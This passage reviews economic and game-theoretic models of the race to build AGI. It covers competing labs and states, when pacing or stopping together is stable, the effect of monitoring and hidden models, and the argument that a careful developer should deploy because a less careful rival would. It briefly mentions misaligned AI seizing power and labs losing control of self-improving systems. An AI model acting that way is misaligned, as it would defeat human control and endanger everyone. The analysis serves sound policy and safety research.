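In both of these models, a team's capability is given, and the team chooses only how much of it to sacrifice for safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give each firm a stock of scarce resources, such as computing power, to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety makes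 AGI less likely to bring "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe, but delays its arrival.

If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

Beyond a critical number of firms, the race continues even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm gains 100 if it builds AGI safely, gets nothing if a rival does, and loses 200 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. With few firms, the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe is 20%, so building it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. With many firms, the chance is 40%, and building it is worth 60 − 80 = −20. The firm would now prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway and take the same risk, the firm can expect −80 from losing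 the race, so it is 60 better off winning.

In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda similarly argues that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The article suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may sincerely want industry-wide rules, because these would relieve the pressure to keep pace. The model shows that such behaviour can be consistent, but not that the executives actually reason this way. An executive who expected AGI to go well, or who wanted rules that would burden newcomers, might act the same way.

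Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner on average. It also makes AGI less likely to end in doom if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more likely if there are more. Dziuda's explanation for the lower risk is that a few well-supplied firms can pursue safety and capability together.

The change of direction probably comes from firms' different attitudes to delay. Below the critical number, a firm wants AGI and hurries partly out of impatience. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, so the firm can put more of them into safety. Above the critical number, a firm expects AGI to be bad for it and has some reason to go slowly to postpone it. Extra resources for everyone weaken that reason, because one firm can delay AGI by less when it is closer. Suppose that a firm supplies a tenth of the industry's total speed and that the time to AGI is inversely proportional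 to that total. By dropping out, the firm can postpone AGI by about 13 months if it is ten years away, but by only about six weeks if it is one year away.

A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in a crowded industry and more dangerous in one with few firms, although it would delay AGI in both. Dziuda favours combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain. The model also provides some grounds for having a cautious public developer and firms that can commit to going slowly. Choosing among these policies would require knowing whether the industry is above or below the critical number of firms, and that depends on how large the danger and the prize are.

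Gan also finds that danger rises with the number of competitors, in a model where each new lab brings its own computing power. In his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them are built on the assumption that being ahead is an advantage.

### How much rests on the assumptions

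Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster a payoff of zero, the bottom of their scale, so a worse disaster shows up as lower enmity, e. If a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −100, a rival's success lies halfway between the other two, so e = 0.5. If the disaster is worth −900, e falls to 0.1. A company worth 10 can lose only that amount, however much damage it does, so its e is about 0.91. With no information about capabilities and μ = 1, two such companies would run a 45% chance of disaster, while two that counted the full loss of 900 would take every precaution.

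Fear of disaster does less to make teams careful when each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. At e = 0.1, the chance of disaster is still 39%. The teams' scores are so close that a weak team that added precautions could lose to an even weaker team that took fewer.

The original model's payoffs are limited because a disaster hurts every team equally and some team always builds the AI. Researchers therefore can't use it to find out whether the teams would prefer that nobody built it, but they can use the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues to do so.

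Teams in the original model also know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, but real developers may not. If two teams believe they have chosen a safety of 0.5 but their tests miss problems and the true figure is 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%, and neither team sees a reason to slow down. However, some precautions make a product more reliable and easier to sell, so taking care may slow developers down less than it does in the model.

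Better safety methods reduce risk less than they otherwise would, because competing labs respond by devoting more computing power to capability research. Gan considers what would happen if labs learned 25% more from safety research each month. If the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise the share of computing power that they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the improvement is lost.

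The assumption of a single winner probably exaggerates the pressure on AI companies, whose rivals usually catch up within months. Gan varies how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. In his main scenario, a lab that arrives a year before two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning. Halving the effect of arriving early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and awarding the prize by lottery reduces it to 12%. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and set the effect of arriving early so that labs would race at the speed he had assumed. The drops are therefore not estimates for the real industry, but they show how much the danger can depend on what first place is worth.

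Finally, each team chooses its safety once, without seeing what the others have done. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that this rules out firms watching each other and coordinating. Companies that release one system after another can see a rival slow down before they decide whether to do the same. They can also learn from a rival's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early. They also find that competition can make firms wait too long, because each would like another to go first and find out whether the technology is safe.

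## When rivals would slow down together and when they would not

Companies that can watch each other might agree on pacing, which means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when two profit-seeking firms would pace without a government making them.

### Racing and pacing in full view

In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and sees what the other does. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or in public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster cannot happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A disaster ends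 both firms' profits for good. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β.

Suppose that the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold, and that λ is constant above it. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year, but they risk losing everything at rate λ. If both pace, they advance at speed g, so their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no danger. With a discount rate r, each firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, are worth:

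both race: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the bottom of its fraction is no larger. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing. If g = 0.5, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, so the firms prefer joint pacing once the chance of disaster reaches roughly 10% a year.

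A firm that is slightly ahead faces a different comparison if its rival will race regardless. Pacing along the threshold briefly lets it escape the hazard λ during that time, but leaves it with less capability than racing would, which costs it profit at rate (1 − g)α. It therefore keeps racing as long as λ is no higher than (1 − g)α, or 0.3 in the example. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. The values below assume a discount rate of 0.3.

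| Hazard rate a year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.4 | 2 | 5 | Only pacing |

At a hazard rate of 0.05, both firms would rather race together than pace together, so they would not agree to pace even if the agreement could be enforced. The problem is an externality, since the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Over ten years of racing, they would accept a 39% chance of disaster.

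The firms are in a trust dilemma between 0.1 and 0.3. This range is (1 − g)β wide, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the more often the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader has reached the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. Pacing while the rival catches up is worth about 0.370 if the rival then paces too, but 0.340 if it keeps racing. On those figures, the leader should pace if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to do the same.

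Pacing also has to start early enough, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety work catches up. In the first example, with a hazard rate of 0.2, two evenly matched firms that have passed the threshold will pause if catching up takes less than about 19 months. If it takes longer, they do better to race, even though both would have preferred to pace from the start.

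Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less by waiting for it. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cutoff from 0.1 to 0.04 and the other from 0.3 to 0.12. Patience also helps if the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, because the worst dangers then come later.

Firms can also sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other stops pacing. This works whenever both prefer joint pacing to joint racing and the hazard is low enough to make the threat believable. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, no firm would carry out the threat, but a leader then has reason to slow down anyway.

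### Models that rivals cannot see

This kind of threat deters a firm only if its rival will notice cheating, and a company could appear to slow down while racing in private with unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building and deploying a model, and assume that rivals see the model only when the firm deploys it. During the lag, a cheating firm builds a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later.

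The greater the danger, the longer the lag can be before pacing fails. With the values above, the longest workable lag is about 2.9 years at a hazard rate of 0.2, but only six months at 0.12. Below 0.1 the firms would not pace even without a lag, and above 0.3 they can pace however long the lag is. Secrecy does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing, because a small hidden lead is then enough to tempt them to stop.

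Companies could therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having outside evaluators, such as the group METR, work inside the company. In this version of the model, a system causes danger only after its release. This simplification may understate the danger of hidden systems, since a real company might already be using one to run its own research.

### Slow news and distrust

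The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can pause and resume at will. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that stopping is permanent. They also assume that the danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race cannot go on forever once λ is above α. Either firm can stop, knowing that the other will see this and have no reason to continue alone. If news travels slowly, the first to stop stands still while its rival pulls ahead, and the danger continues until the rival notices. Endless racing becomes self-enforcing if the news takes longer, on average, than

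(λ − α + β) / (rα)

With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1), the limit is 15 years. Stopping together is worth 10 times current yearly profit and racing forever only 1.2 times, so a firm will take a considerable risk to get its rival to stop. With a lower hazard of 0.6 and less patient firms (a discount rate of 0.3), the limit falls to 28 months, but an equilibrium in which both firms stop still exists. Slow detection alone looks like a fairly weak obstacle to AI companies stopping together, because they would probably notice within two years that a rival's models had stopped improving.

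Distrust can keep two firms racing even when both would be willing to stop. If each thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop, whatever the evidence, neither will stop first, because it would probably give up its position for nothing. Neither will stop on an agreed date either, so both race until disaster strikes. With somewhat more trust, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. With still more trust, a firm is willing to stop first.

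Better monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better. In the illustration with a hazard rate of 1, take two firms that each see only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop:

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both firms can stop on an agreed date. Neither gains by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, because confirmation would take too long.
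- If news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, checking is quick enough to be tempting. Each firm would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops.
- If news takes less than about seven months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon see it and follow.

No amount of monitoring helps if trust is too low. In this illustration, a firm must see at least about a 5% chance that its rival is willing to stop, or about 27% with the lower hazard and higher discount rate. These thresholds are low because a disaster is so likely and stopping together is worth so much. Firms that thought the danger remote would need more trust.

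The result also depends on the danger ending when development stops. Deployed AI agents might remain dangerous. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh find that a high but steady hazard does not lead firms to stop, because they are exposed to it either way. They stop only if further development would raise the hazard enough.

Monitoring that is good enough at the start of a pause may not remain so. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause together while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At first, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement while the leader stayed paused. Two years later, it has 16 times the computing power and would need less than six months. Because the leader has less time to respond to a breach, deterring one takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the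 agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Both are shorter than the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the costs and the countries' payoffs, so the dates are only illustrative, but a pause that lets computing power grow will tend to get harder to police.

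### How much coordination could achieve

Gan also uses his model of competing AI labs to estimate how much coordination would reduce the danger. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three labs compete, they put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' own joint profits, they would put 0.06% into capability research, the period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. A rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would lower the chance from 75% to 47%.

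Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. If the labs learned nothing from that research, going slowly would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, so competing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

Competing labs move much faster than labs under a common rule because each loses more by delaying alone and reduces the danger less. A lab that delays by a month loses 0.25% of the value of its stake to discounting and about another 2.5% because finishing later makes it less likely to win the commercial prize. Its delay reduces the danger by only a third as much as a delay by all three labs would. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by every lab would cut the total hazard over the whole period by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 points is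 enough, because one of the labs still wins the prize and the full reduction counts.

Two forces separate the labs from the common rule. One is the contest for the prize, and the other is the externality, which leads each lab to ignore two-thirds of the danger it adds. Gan removes them separately and together:

| Forces at work | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
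|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. Removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%. Order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger weighs every private gain from speed, including its better chance at the prize, three times as heavily against that danger.

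These results are for a scenario whose 18 months, number of labs and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan fitted the contest to an assumed 50%, so the model cannot be used to test whether real labs race that hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average is 44%, which makes the externality the larger part.

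The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then makes the labs choose a speed of 50%. In a very short takeoff, going faster reduces exposure to dangerous systems so much that a moderate speed is no longer worthwhile. When the risk is low, discounting and the externality alone push the labs past 50%. The 12% limit matters because Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. He argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates because it assumes that the labs are racing.

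A lab achieves much less by slowing down alone. If one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This achieves 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three labs.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so in the model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, although the labs would also put more into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 4%. The model does not measure how well audits catch problems,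 so it may understate what the Accord can do.

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to go slowly would collapse because each lab would gain by breaking it. But these labs choose one research share for the whole period and cannot respond when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, which allows them to slow down together even though their commercial motives are similar to those of Gan's labs. Whether a pledge between real companies would hold depends on how quickly each could detect a breach and respond.

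### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result: however large the catastrophe, fear of it does not slow the race. Two states compete to deploy AGI, and the winner takes everything. Let π be the chance that the AGI is safe, V its value, I the investment needed to deploy it, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each state. The payoffs are:

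deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second = −(1 − π)D

Both lines include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so the loss cancels when a state compares them. Each state prefers to go first when V is greater than I/π, regardless of D.

In an invented example with π = 0.8, V = 50, I = 10 and D = 200, deploying first is worth −10 and coming second is worth −40. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −170 and −200, so going first is still better by 30. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get 0. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss. Here it runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when D is 200 and extends to 262.5 when D is 1,000, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

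The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh comes from one assumption. Tan takes it as the default that the rival is accelerating, so a state that waits gets no safer a world. The rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster. Suppose we change only this, and give a state that holds back a chance q that its rival holds back too. Waiting is then worth −(1 − q)(1 − π)D, which is better than deploying if

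q > (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D)

With D at 200, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to hold back. With D at 1,000, a 15% chance is enough. The size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one makes restraint easier. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which the players choose whether to race before the race has begun. In their model, cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage.

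Roussel and colleagues model two states that could face either situation. In their "preemption world", each state fears its rival's first-mover advantage more than it fears catastrophe, so both race even if they expect this to end in ruin. This is the usual outcome when the states are nearly level. Their "trust world" is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that policy can help move states into a trust dilemma. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on its own scale, above the value of racing alone, on the grounds that deterrence and cooperation would limit the risks. The numbers are judgements, but they show why verification and enforcement might change the states' payoffs as well as their choices.

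The models also differ on the effect of a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to frighten everyone but not to end the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, learning that the hazard is higher than firms thought can be enough to make pacing possible. Tan expects a warning shot to change little by itself, because it raises D for both sides and D cancels out. It would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

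Tan suggests two such changes. The first is to require whoever deploys to put up a deposit, which they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal 2D, the combined loss to both states, to fully align private decisions with the public interest. No one could post that much against a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments. The second change is to share the prize with the loser. In the example with D at 200, giving the loser about 44% of the value of a safe AGI would remove the suicide region.

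He is more doubtful about transparency. If monitoring shows that a rival is years from being able to deploy, the leader can take its time. If it shows that the rival is about to deploy, the side that learns this may rush out an unsafe system first. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have less reason to rush, because they can catch up later and no firm wins permanently.

Tan's assumption is most plausible in the last weeks before a deployment that would permanently decide the contest, when a rival has no time left to notice that a competitor has slowed down and do the same. It is less plausible while companies release one model after another, because a company that slows down can speed up again if its rivals don't follow.

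## The argument that a less careful rival would deploy anyway

The states Tan describes deploy AI because each assumes its rival will. Many people who build AI justify their work with a similar assumption, and add that the rival would be less careful.

The strongest form of the argument concerns a developer that doubts its AI agent is safe while a less careful company is close behind with a similar one. If the developer held back, such agents would still be released, and the careless company would set the pace and decide how much testing counts as normal. The careful developer would lose revenue and have less to spend on its next models. Governments and competitors would have less reason to listen to it. Its safety researchers would have to study older models, although some dangers may appear only in the newest ones. The developer could therefore believe both that its agent is dangerous and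 that releasing it makes the world safer.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends a plan of this kind for companies. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that worried companies and employees should stop regardless of what others do. Alexander, a blogger, would prefer a global pause lasting decades, but he wants a backup plan in case the race continues. Under that plan, the companies that care most about alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) would get as far ahead as they can and pause together just short of superintelligence. They would then "burn the lead" on alignment research and release a system at the last moment before careless rivals overtake them.

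Employees apply the same reasoning to their own jobs. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes safety researchers who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

Aschenbrenner (2024) made an early version of this argument for countries in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological advantage that let an American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He wants the United States and its allies to have that lead, partly for safety. He argues that a two-year lead over China would let them stop for six months at a critical moment, but he expects them to race ahead with no margin for caution if they lead by only two months. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

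### Whether one deployment prevents another

Suppose the careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 20% chance, and the rival is 60% likely to deploy. If the careful developer doesn't deploy, the risk is 0.6 × 20% = 12%. If it deploys and this stops the rival from deploying, the risk is 10%. But if it deploys and the rival is still 60% likely to do so, the world may be exposed to both systems, and the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.88 = 20.8%.

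| Chance that the rival deploys | Risk if the careful developer holds back | Risk if it deploys and stops the rival | Risk if it deploys and does not stop the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 10% | 17.2% |
| 60% | 12% | 10% | 20.8% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 28% |

The careful developer is twice as careful as its rival in every row, yet deploying is sometimes more dangerous than holding back. The argument depends on displacement, meaning the careful developer's system replaces the rival's instead of adding to it. When the rival is 60% likely to deploy, the careful developer should deploy only if doing so has more than an 81% chance of stopping the rival. Even if the rival is otherwise certain to deploy, the chance of stopping it must be above 44%. When the rival is only 40% likely to deploy, holding back is safer even if displacement is certain.

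The last column assumes that the two systems fail independently. If they were so similar that the rival's system would fail whenever the careful developer's did, the 20.8% would drop to 16%, which is still worse than the 12% from holding back.

Displacement is easiest to imagine if the first superintelligence is powerful enough to stop anyone from building another. It is much less likely in an ordinary market. A popular agent may take customers from a competitor, but the competitor usually releases its own agent anyway, and open-weight models tend to follow within months. Most commercial deployments therefore add to the number of systems in use.

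A careful company might instead use its success to make its rivals safer. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique, concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps a company influence policy. In the example, though, this influence would have to cut the rival system's risk from 20% to below 4% to offset the 10% that the careful developer adds.

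Influence is a better justification for release when today's system is fairly safe and the main danger comes from later ones. Suppose releasing an agent now adds half a percentage point of risk, but the resulting influence lowers the risk posed by a rival's future system from 20% to 18%. If the rival is 60% likely to deploy that system, the influence reduces overall risk by 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the release adds.

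However, a company can repeat this calculation at every release, and the influence it expects is always in the future. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes such a drift at Anthropic, which was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all and later came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. Zarkesh, who led an infrastructure team there, was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make the company fall behind.

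### When both sides think they are the careful one

Two rivals can each believe that they are the careful developer in the table. Suppose both systems carry a 15% risk, but each developer estimates its own risk at 10% and the other's at 20%. Each deploys because it expects to displace the other and so reduce the risk from 12% to 10%. At most one of them can be right. If both systems stay deployed, the risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 28%. It would have been 15% if only one developer had deployed, and zero if neither had.

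A developer can make the wrong decision by misjudging only its rival's risk. If the careful developer is right that its own risk is 10%, but the rival's is 15% rather than 20%, holding back leaves a risk of 0.6 × 15% = 9%. Deploying is then a mistake even if it is certain to stop the rival.

Companies have a motive to make this mistake. Zarkesh observes that the more charitably Anthropic views its competitors, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. The company and those employees who want to believe their work does good therefore have an incentive to think badly of competitors. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, admits that he once played down the dangers so that he could keep doing work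 he loved.

Bengio rejects the argument because he thinks no company or country is ready to build such AI safely. Someone could agree with him and still think one company is safer than the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that a developer can be the best alternative and still not be good enough. In the example, even if the more careful developer displaces its rival, a one in ten chance of catastrophe remains.

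Rivals also judge a developer's intentions from the outside. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, compares Alexander's plan with an openly jingoistic call for America to dominate AI. Buterin finds their tones very different but considers them functionally the same, since in both "the good guys" accelerate to reach powerful AI first. One real difference is that Alexander's companies would stop near the end to work on safety, but until then a rival would see only that they were going as fast as they could.

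That may make the rival hurry. The 60% chance that the rival deploys might apply only when a competitor is pressing it. If the chance would be only 40% when the careful developer holds back, then holding back leaves a risk of 8%, and deploying is worse even if it is certain to displace the rival. The calculation has to use how the rival would behave if the careful developer held back, which nobody has observed.

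Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up its rivals. It has advanced the frontier, Chinese companies have trained models on its models' outputs, and its progress has pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that can improve itself. This is an insider's judgement. OpenAI and Google had strong commercial reasons to hurry anyway, so some of that acceleration would probably have happened without Anthropic. But Zarkesh also gives the company a great deal of credit for costly steps such as delaying the training of its next frontier model.

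People who make this argument also treat the race as something the careful developer has to accept. Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because others would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. A company that cites the race as its reason for deploying should therefore be among those working hardest to end it. Companies cannot do this freely because, as Benton notes, agreeing to restrain themselves together could expose them to antitrust liability.

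### Whether racing serves the racer

So far, the example has covered only the risk to the world, but states may care more about their own position. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing is a bad choice even for a state that cares only about itself.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the case for racing to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that a state's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or is likely to. The usual view is then a prisoner's dilemma. If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of these numbers.

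First, they lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, because they think the race's supporters underestimate the danger. Supporters focus on misaligned AI seizing power, which they hope technical research will prevent. But even a perfectly obedient AGI could help a dictator dominate the world, or provoke a rival into a preventive war. AI could also help a state find and destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons, which would make both sides quicker to use theirs in a crisis. Competition might also lead people to gradually hand control of their institutions to AI. Preventing these outcomes takes laws and agreements, and a faster race leaves less time to negotiate them.

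A race also makes safety research less useful. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of their work is testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and finding either does little good if the developer believes it must keep going.

Second, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. That advantage might require a very long lead, such as one state being at the 30th level of capability while its rival is at the 15th. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because current security cannot stop well-resourced states from stealing models, and a desperate rival might sabotage or bomb a data centre. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader could pull further ahead but would also be more likely to lose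 control of its own systems.

With these payoffs, a state no longer gains anything by racing against a restrained rival, since it gets 3 either way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the order of the payoffs matters more than the exact figures, but a small change in one figure can alter that order. A state that valued racing alone at 3.5 would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. And if the rival races, a state still does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0.

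They deny that any rival is certain to race, and they take no position on what a state should do if one were. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little and talent still moved between countries. A state that speeds up because it thinks a race is inevitable may start one. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good, even from a selfish point of view.

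The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss deterrence and cooperation as alternatives. States could threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. This might buy time, but it could end in war if cyberattacks stopped working and missiles were the only option left. Deterrence would also weaken as developers learned to train powerful models without huge data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put more hope in agreements that states can verify, with penalties large enough to make cheating unattractive.

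### How likely a catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the level of risk at which mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. It answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because a state cannot build it and keep it in reserve. To Ash, building AGI is the same as firing it, so a state that held back could not retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

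In the post's model, the first state to build superintelligence gains W at the other's expense if it keeps control of the system. With probability p it loses control, and both states lose D. If neither builds, nothing changes. Racing against a restrained rival is therefore worth (1 − p)W − pD, and a state does better to hold back as well if

p > W / (W + D)

Above this cutoff, the states are in a trust dilemma. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. One reader of the post objected that winning could be at least as good as a catastrophe would be bad, and added that a leader might see superintelligence as a chance to escape death from old age. Such a leader would hold back only if the chance of catastrophe were much higher.

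The harm a state suffers by losing the race does not appear in the formula, so fear of defeat cannot turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the greater that harm, the more trust the states need. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, W = 1 and D = 9. If the harm from losing is 1, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If the harm is 5, that threshold rises to 71%.

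Displacement matters in this model too. The post assumes that the first superintelligence stops any later one, so only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's system can cause one as well, racing against a rival adds to the danger. With the same W and D, and a loss of 1 for the loser, holding back is then the best choice, whatever the rival does, once each system's risk is above about 11%. If the loss is 5, the threshold rises to 43%. A state that greatly fears defeat may therefore race even when this nearly doubles the chance of catastrophe.

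Other analysts start from different payoffs. Root (2026) begins *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that both end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. The models reach different results largely because they use different values for victory, defeat and catastrophe, which no experiment can measure.

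### What a lead is good for

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could hold. He argues that if a lead of a few months might be permanent, each side will be tempted to break the treaty and will fear that the other is about to. Better verification could ease that fear, but it would not remove the temptation if breaking the treaty really did bring a permanent victory.

Alexander objects that people who would simply stop have no plan for what happens if the race continues without them. He would keep the lead until the end so that researchers could study systems on the brink of superintelligence and use them to help with the work. If each month of this work removed a fifth of the remaining risk, a six-month lead would cut a 10% risk to about 2.6%, but a one-month lead would cut it only to 8%. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month.

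The plan also requires a leader to give up its lead just when winning looks closest. A company that has spent years treating any loss of position as dangerous may find another reason to keep going. Alexander recognises this problem, since one of his aims is to make sure that companies actually give up their lead when the time comes.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an earlier article on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety measures would affect the American lead so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If so, the United States could require more testing without losing its lead to a less careful rival. This argument does not apply to two companies that are only weeks apart, because even a short delay can change which one is first.

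### Racing a rival who is not racing

The physicist Leó Szilárd conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. Yet in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an atomic programme, because Szilárd feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, uses this history to warn people who worry about AI.

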